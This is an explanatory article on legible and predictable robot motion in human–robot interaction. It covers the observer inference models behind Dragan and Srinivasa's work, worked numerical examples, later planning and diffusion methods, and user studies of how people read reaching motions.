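# Legible and Predictable Robot Motion: How Robots Shape What People Infer, and When That Misleads

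## What is the difference between predictable and legible motion?

Researchers in human–robot interaction call a robot's motion predictable if it matches what a person who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if it lets a person who doesn't know the goal work it out early. Suppose two bottles stand close together on a table, and a robot arm reaches for the one on the right. If you know the target, you expect the hand to go straight there, so a straight reach is predictable. If you don't know the target, a straight reach leaves you unsure for much of the way, because a reach for the left bottle would start almost identically. If the hand instead swings out to the right before closing on the bottle, the path looks a little odd, but it is legible because you can tell early which bottle the robot is going for. For some years, many roboticists took the two words to describe the same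 property.

### Functional, predictable and legible

Most robots move in a way that Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, her doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, calls functional. The robot reaches its goal and avoids collisions, but the planner doesn't account for an observer. This is enough for a packaging robot in a cage, but the motion can look strange from close by. Many planners build a path from randomly drawn arm positions, so the arm may take a different route each time it does the same job. Planners that optimize a path, for example by minimizing its length, produce more regular motion, and a slight shift in the bottle's position shifts the path only slightly. Dragan calls such motion consistent rather than predictable, because a path can be regular without being the one a bystander expected.

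The standard definitions of the other two terms come from *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014). Predictable motion "matches what an observer would expect, given the goal". Legible motion "enables an observer to quickly and confidently infer the correct goal". In the second definition, the observer does not know the goal and is choosing among candidate goals, which here are the two bottles.

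The words "quickly" and "confidently" are important to the definition of legibility. Anyone can see which bottle the robot was reaching for once its fingers close on it, so legibility depends on how much sooner the observer is sure. For example, when two people clear a table together and one reaches for the empty bottle, the other can see where that hand is going and already be moving towards the plate beside it. Predictability matters at a different point in the same job, when you know what your partner is about to do and would like them to do it the way you imagined.

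Both definitions depend on the person watching, so two people with different expectations can disagree about whether the same reach was predictable. The definitions also apply to more than the path of the hand. Dragan describes a robot that opens its gripper wider than it needs to, to show an onlooker that it is about to pick up the larger of two objects.

### Two inferences in opposite directions

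The two definitions draw on a distinction from psychology. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, describe two ways in which people connect actions with goals. In a goal-to-action inference, you know the goal and anticipate the action. If you know your friend is making coffee, you expect her to fetch water, heat it and put coffee in something. In an action-to-goal inference, you see the action and work out the goal, as when you watch her at the counter and conclude that she is making coffee. People switch between the two all the time. If you expect her to reach for the instant coffee and her hand goes to the tea bags, you change your mind about which drink she is making.

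Dragan and Srinivasa applied this to robots, treating paths as actions and end positions as goals. Predictable motion matches the path an observer would infer from knowing the goal (goal-to-action inference). Legible motion lets the observer infer the goal from the path correctly and early (action-to-goal inference).

Observers can't infer an action from a goal, or a goal from an action, on the evidence alone. There are countless ways to make coffee, and nobody expects most of them. A person who pours water from a bottle into a cup might want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup or measure the water. Observers need an extra assumption to narrow the possibilities, and Csibra and Gergely compare three possible ways of doing this. Observers may remember what similar actions led to before. They may imagine themselves in the actor's place and ask what they would be trying to do. Or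 they may reason teleologically, assuming that the actor is taking an efficient route to some goal and looking for the goal that would make the behaviour efficient.

For a robot, the third candidate, teleological reasoning, is the most promising. Memory doesn't help much with a machine you have never seen move, and imagining yourself in its place works badly when the robot's arm bends where yours doesn't. Dragan builds on teleological reasoning because it fits well with existing mathematics in robotics and machine learning, and because there is evidence that people apply it to nonhuman things.

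Some of that evidence comes from infants. In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, Csibra and Gergely (1998) propose the principle of rational action, which holds that a goal explains an action only if the action looks like the most justifiable way to reach that goal in the circumstances. They illustrate it with an experiment in which infants watched an animation of a small circle repeatedly approaching a large one by jumping over a rectangle. The experimenters then removed the rectangle. Infants of nine and twelve months looked longer when the small circle kept jumping than when it took a new, straight route, and longer looking usually indicates that an infant has seen something unexpected. The jump was familiar, but without the obstacle there was no longer a reason for it. Csibra and Gergely's 2007 review lists studies in which infants apply the principle to people,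 hands, puppets, robots and geometric shapes.

Csibra and Gergely point out that this reasoning goes wrong when the observer knows too little about the actor's constraints. A person who doesn't know which movements are easy for a particular arm may misjudge what is efficient for it, and so misread the robot even when the principle holds.

Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009) turn this reasoning into a calculation in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*. In ordinary planning, an agent has a goal and looks for actions that reach it efficiently. They propose that an observer does the reverse, inferring the goal from the actions. For each possible goal, the observer considers how likely an agent with that goal would be to move in the way just seen, and combines this with how plausible the goal was to begin with. The observer assumes the agent is only approximately efficient, so a small detour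 makes a goal less likely without ruling it out. In three experiments, people watched animated figures move through simple mazes and judged where they were heading or what they would do next, and models of this kind predicted the judgments well. The authors limit their claim because a maze with a few marked goals is much simpler than a setting like a kitchen.

### When the two coincide and when they separate

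If only one bottle is left on the table, the robot's hand reaches straight for it, as you would expect. You know the goal at once because there is nothing else the hand could plausibly be reaching for. In this case predictable motion is also legible, and the robot makes its goal clear just by moving as expected.

This is no longer true once the bottle is back. The straight reach still fits the right-hand bottle very well, but its first half fits the left-hand bottle nearly as well. To use invented numbers, an observer might expect a straight start 90% of the time if the robot were going for the right bottle and 80% of the time if it were going for the left. If both bottles seemed equally likely beforehand, the observer who sees a straight start should put the chance of the right bottle at only about 53%. The same observer might expect a start that swings out to the right 5% of the time for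 the right bottle and 0.5% of the time for the left. Seeing that swing should put the chance of the right bottle at about 91%. The swing is much less likely than the straight start but much more informative, because a movement identifies a goal by fitting it better than it fits the other goals.

Dragan describes this as the difference between inferring a goal and conveying one. An observer inferring a goal sees one movement and compares possible goals, while a robot conveying its goal starts with that goal and compares possible movements. The movement most typical of a goal often doesn't distinguish it well from other goals. The curved reach is an example of exaggeration, a departure from the efficient path that makes one goal look more likely than the others.

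How much predictable and legible motion differ depends on the scene. Dragan and Srinivasa note that the robot has to exaggerate its motion more when the bottles stand closer together. When the target is the middle of three objects in a row, the straight path is both the most predictable and the most legible, because a bend to either side would suggest a neighbouring object. Legible motion is therefore not always curved, and whether a path is legible depends on what else the robot might have been reaching for.

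Dragan and Srinivasa explain the distinction with handwriting, which is where the word "legible" comes from. A person writing a note for someone else forms the letters carefully so that the reader can make them out. In a diary, the same person writes out of habit and with as little effort as possible. The diary's scrawl is predictable because friends who opened it would expect that scrawl and be surprised by careful lettering, while the note is legible because it is easy to read. The comparison is loose in at least one respect, since neat letters are easier to read whatever else the writer might have written, whereas the outward swing of the robot's hand helps only because of the bottle on the other side.

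### How roboticists came to separate them

Dragan and Srinivasa say earlier work tended to assume that if a robot moves as people expect, its intentions will automatically be clear. They cite papers by Alami and colleagues from 2006, Beetz and colleagues from 2010, and Kruse and colleagues from 2012. The assumption is understandable because it holds whenever there is only one possible goal. It also led to two approaches. One was to make robots more predictable, for example by having them learn from human demonstrations, and expect legibility to follow. The other was to keep the robot's movements where the person could see them. As late as 2013, Lichtenthäler and Kirsch defined legibility as both expressing intent and matching expectations.

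Other researchers turned to animators, who have long had to make drawn figures understandable. In *Expressing Thought*, Takayama, Dooley and Ju (2011) addressed the problem that a robot stands still while it computes a path and then starts abruptly. Even robotics researchers had mistaken a computing robot for an idle one and narrowly escaped a moving arm. The team tried anticipation, an animation technique that prepares the audience for an action before it happens. Dooley, an animator at Pixar, made clips of a PR2 robot doing tasks such as opening a door or delivering a drink. In some clips the robot first showed forethought, for instance by looking around the door handle and scratching its head. The team showed the clips online to 273 people. Forethought influenced how they perceived the robot but did not make them significantly more likely to name the right task when they described what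 it was trying to do, so people can see that a robot is about to act without knowing what it will do.

Animators cannot draw every movement a robot will make, so Gielniak and Thomaz, who had already automated anticipation, wrote an algorithm that exaggerates a robot's gestures automatically (*Enhancing Interaction Through Exaggerated Motion Synthesis*, 2012). It finds the joint movements that contribute most to a gesture, strengthens them and damps the rest. They tried it on Simon, a humanoid torso that acted out one of Aesop's fables, and reported that exaggerated gestures held people's attention and helped them remember the story. But the algorithm exaggerates in the animator's sense, by making the same gesture bigger. It does not account for the goals an onlooker might confuse, so when a robot reaches for one of two bottles, a bigger reach does not necessarily make it clearer which one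 it is reaching for.

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued that legibility and predictability are fundamentally different and often contradict each other. They defined each property by its own inference and reported an experiment that showed the contradiction with human observers. Designers could therefore no longer assume that planning expected motion would also make it clear. Later that year, in *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) presented a method for robots to generate legible motion, with a limit on how surprising it may become. The resulting motion was again exaggerated, although this time nobody had copied the exaggeration from animation. The planner was instructed only to make the right goal probable in the observer's eyes, and it produced bent paths as a result.

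A legible motion planner chooses a movement for its effect on what a person believes, and Dragan and Srinivasa write that legible motion "manipulates" the observer's expectation. This raises a question of honesty even when the resulting belief is true, because the same calculation can also be used to find the movement most likely to produce a false belief.

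## How does a robot compute motion that shows its goal?

To plan a movement for its effect on an observer, a robot has to predict what the observer will infer from it. Dragan and Srinivasa base that prediction on the observer's idea of efficiency. Given the paths a person would consider efficient for reaching each bottle, the robot can work out which bottle the person would infer from a half-finished reach, then search for a reach that leads them to the right one early.

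### What the observer expects

The calculation starts with a cost function, C, which scores how inefficient each path would look to the observer. Because C describes the observer's expectations, it can leave out things that matter only to an engineer, such as wear on the joints, and it can include where the robot is looking. If people expect the hand to go straight to the object, C can be the length of the path. Dragan and Srinivasa mostly use a related function, half the sum of the hand's squared speed over the whole movement. Dragan shows in her thesis that the path that minimizes this function has no acceleration, so it is a straight line at constant speed.

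A robot can compute predictable motion from the cost C alone. The predictable path from a start S to a goal G is the one with the lowest cost. Dragan and Srinivasa also give every path a predictability score of exp(−C), which is e raised to the power −C, so each extra unit of cost divides the score by e (about 2.72).

### From half a reach to a probability

Now suppose the hand has left S and reached some point Q, and the person watching doesn't know the goal. The observer model has to supply P(G | path so far), the probability that the robot is heading for G given what it has done. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on evidence, turns the question round:

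P(G | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | G) · P(G)

P(G) is how likely the goal seemed to the observer before the robot moved. It is the same for every goal if the observer has no reason to favour one. P(path so far | G) is how likely a robot going for G would be to start this way. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities that add up to one, the robot calculates the right-hand side for each candidate goal and divides each result by their total.

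To find P(path so far | G), imagine every path the robot could take from S to G. Some of them begin with the piece the observer has just seen. The answer is the share of the total probability that belongs to those paths, which means the model needs a probability for each whole path. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that costlier paths are exponentially less probable:

P(path) ∝ exp(−C(path))

They take this from work on maximum entropy by Ziebart and colleagues (2008). The model assumes that the observer has only a rough expectation of the average cost of the robot's path. Many probability distributions fit that average, and the principle of maximum entropy selects the one that adds no other assumptions, which is the exponential distribution. An observer who expected the lowest possible cost would be certain that the robot would take the optimal path. The higher the cost the observer expects,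 the less a detour surprises them.

Costs add up along a path, so the probability of a path is the probability of the part already seen multiplied by the probability of the part to come. The share then becomes:

P(path so far | G) = exp(−C(path so far)) · (sum of exp(−C) over all paths from Q to G) / (sum of exp(−C) over all paths from S to G)

There are infinitely many paths in each sum, and strictly speaking the sums are integrals. Laplace's approximation makes them manageable. The cheapest path contributes most, and its neighbours contribute less the more they cost, so the whole sum comes to roughly a constant times exp(−V). Here V is the cost-to-go, and V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of reaching G from Q. If C is quadratic, the constant is the same for every goal and drops out when the robot divides by the total. This leaves the observer model:

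P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)) · P(G)

The numerator contains the cost of the best path to G that begins with the robot's motion so far, and the denominator contains the cost of the best path to G from the start. Their ratio is exp(−detour), where the detour is the extra cost that the motion so far has already made unavoidable if G is the goal. A goal stays probable as long as the motion has added little extra cost to reaching it. This is the teleological reasoning that Csibra and Gergely describe, in numerical form.

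The term C(path so far) is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the robot divides by the total. In this model, the observer's belief therefore depends on where the hand is now, not on how it got there. A robot that circled the kitchen three times before arriving at Q would leave the modelled observer as confident as one that went there directly. A real person would start to wonder what the robot was doing, so Dragan and Srinivasa also cap the cost, a limit called the trust region.

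### Scoring a path and improving it

The probability of the true goal changes as the hand moves, and a planner needs one number for the whole path. The legibility score is a weighted average of that probability over time:

legibility(path) = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) makes the early part of the movement count for more. A simple choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement, so the weight shrinks steadily to zero at the end. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1.

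*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference between legible and predictable planning in terms of probabilities. A legible planner looks for the path that maximises the posterior, P(goal | path), which depends on every candidate goal. A predictable planner instead maximises the likelihood, P(path | goal), which depends only on the robot's actual goal.

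Dragan and Srinivasa use gradient ascent to find a path with a high score. The planner stores the path as a sequence of waypoints and starts with the predictable path. It calculates which way to move each waypoint to raise the score, moves them all a little, and repeats. A smoothing step spreads each move along the rest of the path to prevent kinks.

With two equally likely goals, the nudge at each waypoint is

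f(t) · P · (1 − P) · (slope of V for the other goal − slope of V for the true goal)

where P is the current probability of the true goal. The last bracket points in the direction that makes the other goal costlier to reach, relative to the true one. If C is path length and the two bottles are equally far from the start, that direction at the start is exactly sideways, away from the wrong bottle. The product P · (1 − P) is largest when P is one half, so the push is strongest where the observer is least sure, and f(t) strengthens it further near the beginning. The path therefore swings out early, which is why exaggeration appears although nobody programmed it.

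### Two bottles in numbers

The following illustration uses path length as C. The hand starts at (0, 0), the robot wants the right-hand bottle at (3, 10), and a second bottle stands at (−3, 10). The observer considers the two equally likely beforehand. (Path length isn't quadratic, so Laplace's approximation is rougher here than with squared speed, but the arithmetic is easier to follow.)

Both bottles are √(3² + 10²) = 10.44 units from the start, so the terms for S cancel along with the path so far. Only the remaining distances matter. Writing V_R and V_L for the distances from the hand to the right and left bottles, the model reduces to:

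P(right bottle | path so far) = 1 / (1 + exp(V_R(Q) − V_L(Q)))

A quarter of the way along the direct path, the hand is at (0.75, 2.5). Its distance is √(2.25² + 7.5²) = 7.83 to the right bottle and √(3.75² + 7.5²) = 8.39 to the left one. The difference is −0.555, exp(−0.555) = 0.574, and 1/(1 + 0.574) = 0.64. The table gives the same calculation for a point further along and for two points on an exaggerated path.

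| Path | Hand at | Distance to right bottle | Distance to left bottle | Probability of right bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | (0.75, 2.5) | 7.83 | 8.39 | 0.64 |
| Direct | (1.5, 5) | 5.22 | 6.73 | 0.82 |
| Exaggerated | (2.5, 2.5) | 7.52 | 9.30 | 0.86 |
| Exaggerated | (4, 5) | 5.10 | 8.60 | 0.97 |

The modelled observer is more confident of the goal a quarter of the way up the exaggerated path than halfway up the direct one. At (4, 5), the hand is further out than the bottle and has to come back. The path's three straight pieces measure 3.54, 2.92 and 5.10, for a total of 11.55, which is about 11% longer than the direct path.

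A rough legibility score is the weighted average of the probabilities at the start and at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way up, with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, assuming the hand climbs at the same steady rate on both paths. The direct path scores 0.65 and the exaggerated path 0.75. No path could score above 0.80, because the observer always begins at 50%. The direct path scores higher on predictability. The exaggerated path has a cost 1.11 units higher, so under the model a robot going for the right bottle is only a third as likely to take it as the direct path.

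### What shapes a legible path

If the bottles move closer together, to (1.5, 10) and (−1.5, 10), the probability of the right bottle on the direct path is only 0.54 a quarter of the way along and 0.61 at halfway, so the hand's path has to bend more.

Shrinking the whole scene has a similar effect. With every coordinate halved, the two values on the original direct path fall from 0.64 and 0.82 to 0.57 and 0.68. Dragan and Srinivasa explain that when both goals are near, the robot could still switch to the other one with only a small detour, so its movement so far is weaker evidence of its goal. This makes sense when the scene really is smaller, but the values also fall if the same scene is measured in a larger unit. If the bottles stood one unit apart, the right one would get a probability of only 0.73 even with the robot's hand already on it. Someone therefore has to decide how many units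 of cost a person would regard as a large detour, and several later methods include a separate parameter for this.

The time weighting changes where the path bends. More weight on the first moments makes the path bend early, and more weight on later moments moves the bend towards the goal.

Suppose the example has a third bottle at (0, 10), between the other two, and this bottle is the target. Halfway along the straight path, at (0, 5), the middle bottle has a probability of only 0.42, and the outer two have 0.29 each. If the hand drifts one unit to the right, to (1, 5), the middle bottle's probability falls to 0.39 and the right-hand bottle's rises to 0.45, so the modelled observer would guess wrong.

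Obstacles complicate C because people expect a robot to keep clear of them. Dragan and Srinivasa add a penalty for coming close to an obstacle and let the planner run for up to 100,000 rounds. The legible path passes much closer to the obstacle than the predictable one, because moving toward that side shows which of the two goals the robot is heading for. The penalty represents only what the observer expects, so a designer who needs a guaranteed clearance has to add it as a separate constraint.

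The planner may also miss the highest-scoring path, because gradient ascent climbs to the nearest peak of the score, which needn't be the highest. Different starting paths can therefore lead to different results. Dragan and Srinivasa point out that the planner can stop at a lower peak even with their simplest cost function, and that starting from the predictable path doesn't prevent this.

### When the cost-to-go is hard to find

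In the bottle example, V is a straight-line distance, which takes one line of arithmetic. Dragan and Srinivasa's squared-speed cost also has a formula for V, which lets them compute legible motion for a whole robot arm in real time. But when an arm with many joints has to avoid obstacles, V has no formula, and finding it means planning the lowest-cost path from a given arm position to a goal. The legibility score depends on V for every candidate goal at every point of the path, and the planner changes the path in every round. With two goals, 100 waypoints and 1,000 rounds, a single reach would require solving 200,000 planning problems.

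Dragan and Srinivasa suggest approximating V, and they point out that the approximation only has to lead to the same legible path as the exact V. A planner might omit whole components of C, or consider only the position of the hand and not the elbow, and get V badly wrong with little effect on which bottle looks more likely. They leave open which simplifications preserve the path.

The arm also needs a definition of C. A robot with few ways of moving, such as a wheeled robot, can learn C from a person's demonstrations, but Dragan found this intractable for arms with many joints.

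### Plans made of separate actions

A robot can also reveal its goal through the order of its actions. If it could be making either tea or coffee, a robot making tea might fetch the tea bags before the water, since fetching water would fit either drink. The same reasoning about goals applies, with a list of actions in place of the path and C as the cost of that list.

*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) uses existing planning software. For each candidate goal, the software finds the lowest-cost plan and the lowest-cost plan that includes the actions the observer has seen. Dividing the first cost by the second gives a number between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more sense the actions make for that goal. Unlike Dragan and Srinivasa's difference, this ratio doesn't depend on units, though a temperature parameter must still set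 how sharply the observer reacts to it. The robot then uses the software to generate up to 200 different plans for its true goal, scores each one after every step, and picks the plan with the best average score after a penalty for length.

Persiani and Hellström ran the method on nine standard planning problems, with ten versions of each and four candidate goals per version. The extra length of the legible plans varied greatly between problems. With no penalty for length, the plans chosen in a kitchen problem scored 1.43 times as high for legibility as the shortest plan and were 26% longer. In a block-stacking problem, they scored 2.44 times as high but were more than six times as long, because the robot could keep raising its score by repeating loops of actions. A strong penalty for length eliminated the loops and nearly all the extra legibility. Persiani and Hellström conclude that lengthening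 a plan could always make it more legible, but their figures for an intrusion-detection problem show no gain when the observer sees every action. They did not test the plans on people.

Their paper also makes explicit that the robot needs a model of the observer's model of the robot, a point Dragan and Srinivasa leave implicit. In a rescue example, a robot searches a building while a commander follows its position on a map that doesn't show the obstacles. The robot has to compute legibility on the commander's map, where every corridor looks clear, and its own costs on the real one. If the commander's map differs too much from what the robot assumes, a route chosen to be legible may look pointless.

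Other researchers start from an observer who can't see everything. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati set out this problem in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018), and Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, describe it in full as the controlled-observability planning problem. The observer knows what the robot can do and which goals it might have, but different actions may look the same. Someone watching a warehouse robot on a poor camera might see it carry a box but not be able to tell which one. The observer keeps a list of every situation that fits what they have seen. After each new observation, they update the list by working out which actions could have produced that observation from each situation on it.

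The robot looks for a plan that leaves the observer with at most j possible goals, where j is a chosen number. Tracking every possible situation takes a lot of computation, so the search begins by following just one and adds more in later rounds. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati show that this search will find a suitable plan if there is one. They tested it on three standard planning problems and demonstrated it with a Fetch robot in a cooking task. Unlike legible motion, the plan doesn't have to make the goal clear early, because in the version the book describes, the observer receives the observations only after the robot has finished. A person working beside the robot would usually need to know the goal sooner.

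Faria and colleagues instead give the robot a reward for legibility at every step. *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out their method, the Policy Legible Markov Decision Process. It represents each possible objective by its own reward function. For an action a in a situation s, Q_n(s, a) is the total reward the robot could still collect for objective n if it took that action and then acted as well as possible. The legible reward is the probability an observer would give the true objective on seeing the action:

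P(objective n | s, a) ∝ exp(β · Q_n(s, a)) / (sum of exp(β · Q_m(s, a)) over all objectives m) · P(objective n)

The parameter β sets how strongly the observer reacts to differences in Q, playing the same role as the units of C in the bottle example. The robot can then use ordinary methods to find the actions that maximize this reward, and the 2024 paper describes the approach as simple to compute. But the formula has no counterpart to the term exp(−V_G(S)) in Dragan and Srinivasa's model, so an objective that is nearer or worth more looks more probable from the outset, whichever action the robot takes.

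*Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) illustrates such behaviour in a game where agents collect apples. The optimal route to the gold apple is direct and passes close to several others, while the legible route stays as far from the other apples as possible. The paper uses Faria and colleagues' method rather than a newer one that learns legible behaviour directly from the environment, partly because it finds solutions faster and partly because the newer method assumes that every agent in the team is trying to be legible.

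All these methods assume that the robot will eventually reach a goal, but a patrolling or cleaning robot may never finish. *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (2022) handles this by comparing reward regions instead of goal locations. Without retraining the robot, it adjusts the robot's choice of actions so that an observer can tell which of its learned behaviours it is following.

In some teams, everyone already knows the goal but needs to know the order of the work. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) proposes t-predictability for this case. A plan is t-predictable if an observer who knows the goal can guess the remaining actions after seeing the first t. The robot can choose both the beginning and the ending of its plan, so it searches for a beginning from which an observer can guess the rest.

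### Generators that learn from examples

Several recent methods, most of them using diffusion models, avoid computing V by training a neural network on example paths. To train a diffusion model, engineers add random noise to the examples and adjust the network until it can remove the noise. The trained model then turns pure noise, step by step, into a new path that resembles the examples. Legibility Diffuser (Bronars, Cheng and Xu, 2024) steers such a model towards the most legible of the paths it has learned.

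Legibility Diffuser is designed to make every motion as legible as possible. Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) made the degree of legibility adjustable in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*. The user sets a number between −1 and 1, using 1 to request the most legible path, 0 a predictable path, and −1 a path that leaves the goal as unclear as possible. One diffusion model generates a path to match the number, and a second converts the path into robot movements.

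To label their training paths, Shi and colleagues use a much simpler model of the observer than Dragan and Srinivasa's. It assumes that the probability of finding the robot at a given point falls off in a bell curve with distance from its goal, and it ignores the cost of the path and where the robot started. With two bottles side by side, the formula depends only on how far left or right the hand is, so it gives the same result for a hand that has barely set off as for one that has almost arrived, provided both are equally far to the right. The team generated curved paths of many shapes, scored them with extra weight on the early part, and ranked them from −1 to 1. A label of 0 therefore marks the middle of the ranking, which corresponds to the predictable path only if the examples are evenly spread on either side of that path.

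They tested the method on reaching for one of two blocks, in a flat simulation and a three-dimensional one with a simulated Franka arm. At the most legible setting, it did about as well as Legibility Diffuser. In the three-dimensional test with the red block as target, it scored 3.88 on a measure of distance from the wrong block, compared with 3.85 for Legibility Diffuser and 3.05 for a standard diffusion model not designed for legibility. As the user raised the setting from −1 to 1, the paths became steadily more legible by the team's own score, so the control worked as designed. No one watched the motion, so the tests don't show whether people would notice the difference.

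Someone still has to choose the value of an adjustable setting. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues instead make the motion more legible or more direct depending on whether the scene is ambiguous. In principle, they call a scene ambiguous if, at some point on the efficient path, the true goal leads another by less than some threshold. In the bottle example, the true goal leads by about 0.27 after a quarter of the way (roughly 0.64 to 0.36). In practice, they use a quicker test: they draw an ellipse around the stretch leading to the target and check whether another object falls inside it. If one does, a small added network bends the path to make it more legible. Otherwise, a second network makes it more direct.

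The two added networks learned from the most legible fifth and the most efficient fifth of 200 simulated demonstrations. In ambiguous reaching scenes, the method kept further from the wrong object than the standard diffusion model (0.70 against 0.52, on a scale fitted to the training data) but was less efficient (0.43 against 0.67). Legibility Diffuser, which the team had to rebuild because the original code wasn't available, scored 0.89 for distance and 0.13 for efficiency. In scenes with no ambiguity, the new method was the most efficient of the three. The team also ran it on a real Franka Panda arm, where computing a movement took about five seconds. They note that the method is unlikely to produce paths more legible than those in its training data, and leave tests with human observers to future work.

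In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot arm and the robot helps, so the robot has no goal of its own and has to guess the person's. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) proposes that the arm move in a way that shows which goal it has inferred, and adjust how much control it takes based on its confidence in that guess. The person can then see a wrong guess early enough to correct it.

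## Do people read the motion as the model predicts?

A planner can maximize the legibility score and still confuse people, because the score measures only a modelled observer's confidence. Researchers have compared that model with real observers mostly by showing people a reaching hand and asking which object it is reaching for. The results support the basic idea, but people's expectations vary more than a single cost function C allows.

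### One reach, three characters

Dragan and colleagues ran the first such test for their 2013 conference paper, and Dragan and Srinivasa describe it in full in their 2014 article. They recruited 432 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person saw one of three characters reach for the right-hand of two objects that stood close together. The characters were a simulated point robot (a dot moving across a flat scene), a two-armed mobile robot called HERB, and a human.

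For each character, the team made two videos, one with a higher predictability score and one with a higher legibility score. HERB's direct reach scored 0.54 for predictability and 0.63 for legibility, while its exaggerated reach scored 0.42 and 0.67, so the model's legibility scores differed only slightly. The team tried to vary only the hand's path. They kept HERB's timing, elbow position and finger movements the same in both videos, and they cropped out the human's head so viewers couldn't infer the goal from the eyes.

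To measure predictability, the team showed people the character before it moved, told them its goal, and asked them to imagine and draw the path it would take. People then watched the video and rated from 1 to 7 how well it matched that path. Each person rated both paths. To measure legibility, the team asked different people to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal, and recorded the time and the guess. Each of these people saw only one video, because the goal was the same in every video.

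On average, people rated the predictable paths 0.8 points closer to what they had imagined than the legible ones. For legibility, the team combined speed and accuracy into one score. A wrong guess scored zero, and a right guess scored higher the earlier it came. The legible paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while someone who picked a goal and a moment at random would average 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant but small. The choice of path accounted for about 2% of the variation in people's answers (η² = .02 for both measures).

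The response score treats a wrong guess as if the person would never have corrected it, although everyone knows the goal once the hand arrives. The team therefore also estimated the chance of a correct guess at each moment, assuming everyone starts at 50% and ends at 100%. This chance was higher for the legible paths throughout. Their advantage looked smaller for the human arm, where people guessed accurately but late. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that people have firm ideas about how human arms move and lose confidence when one moves even slightly oddly. But the main analysis found no significant difference between the characters in how much the legible path helped, so this explanation is based on a pattern in the graphs.

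The predictability result for the human arm is also in doubt. Dragan and Srinivasa count it as support, but the p-value in their article is 0.28, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. This may be a misprint. In a later experiment on the limits of exaggeration, they report p = 0.45 for t = 2.43, which would normally give a value below 0.05, so both p-values may be missing a zero after the decimal point.

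### What people expected of HERB

The predictability result for HERB contradicted the model, because people found the exaggerated reach at least as close to their expectations as the direct one. Their drawings help explain this average. People expected the dot and the human arm to move in a straight line, but for HERB some drew straight lines and others drew something like the legible path.

Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five people with no technical background how they would expect HERB to reach, and why. All five gave different answers. One expected the hand to come in from the right because they thought it was so big that it would otherwise knock over the other object. Another also expected it to come from the right, but because they thought a robot would be more careful than a person. A third expected HERB to move one joint at a time, in two straight segments, because they didn't think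 it was flexible enough for a natural reach. The fourth expected a grasp from above, which would suit HERB's hand better, and the fifth thought HERB would push against the other object for support.

Each of these people expected a reach that made sense given what they believed about the robot. Csibra and Gergely had warned that observers can misjudge an actor's constraints, and here every observer assumed different ones. C therefore has to fit the particular observer, and may differ between two people watching the same arm. Five interviews are too few to show which expectations are common, but they show that not everyone expects the direct reach by default.

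HERB's exaggerated reach still seems to have helped people guess the goal, even though the team had the wrong C for many of them. The swing to the right only has to look stranger in a reach for the left-hand object than in a reach for the right-hand one, and it does under many different choices of C. A planner may therefore need a more accurate C to match people's expectations than to reveal its goal.

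Besides having the robot learn C from demonstrations, Dragan and Srinivasa suggest letting the observer get used to the robot. Their preliminary work suggests that familiarity helps when the robot minimizes squared speed but has severe limits, especially when the robot minimizes something less natural.

The abstract of the 2013 paper claims that the experiments "validate" the prediction that predictability and legibility can contradict each other. The 2014 article describes the support as partial, which is fairer. The team hypothesized only that some pair of paths exists in which one is more predictable and the other more legible. Six videos of one reach can show that such pairs exist, but not how common they are or whether the two scores would rank other paths correctly.

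### Is a curved reach clearer than a straight one?

Two later studies tested exaggerated reaches in other settings, and at first sight both count against the model.

Zhao, Shome and colleagues, in *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*, used a real Baxter robot instead of the videos and a row of 15 cups instead of the two objects. Ten of the cups served as targets. Thirty people sat close to the robot and turned a pointer towards the cup they thought the robot was reaching for. The team recorded when the pointer entered the correct zone for the last time. Each person watched 150 eight-second reaches.

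Zhao and colleagues compared five kinds of reach and found that people were quickest to read a straight reach in which the hand pointed at the cup throughout. A curved reach with the hand pointing at the cup came second, which surprised the team, given the earlier findings. The difference between these two reaches was not significant in any of the nine analyses, which covered three rounds of trials at three levels of precision (the right cup, within one cup, within two cups). The study is therefore weak evidence that straight motion is clearer than curved, although other researchers have since cited it for that claim.

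The result is also compatible with the model, which gives a straight path to the middle object of three. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a curve is more likely to confuse people when the targets are crowded together. They borrowed the curve's shape from earlier work instead of computing the most legible path for each cup, so their study tests that shape rather than the planner.

Two other findings are firmer and more of a problem for the model. When the hand took the same straight path but pointed at the table instead of the cup, people took significantly longer to settle on the right target. An observer model that tracks only the hand's position can't tell those two reaches apart. The hardest motion to read early on was the one that minimized the change in the robot's joint angles. Minimizing that change is a good definition of efficiency for an engineer, but a person watching the hand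 wouldn't use it. People got better at reading this motion with practice, but they still read it less well than the others.

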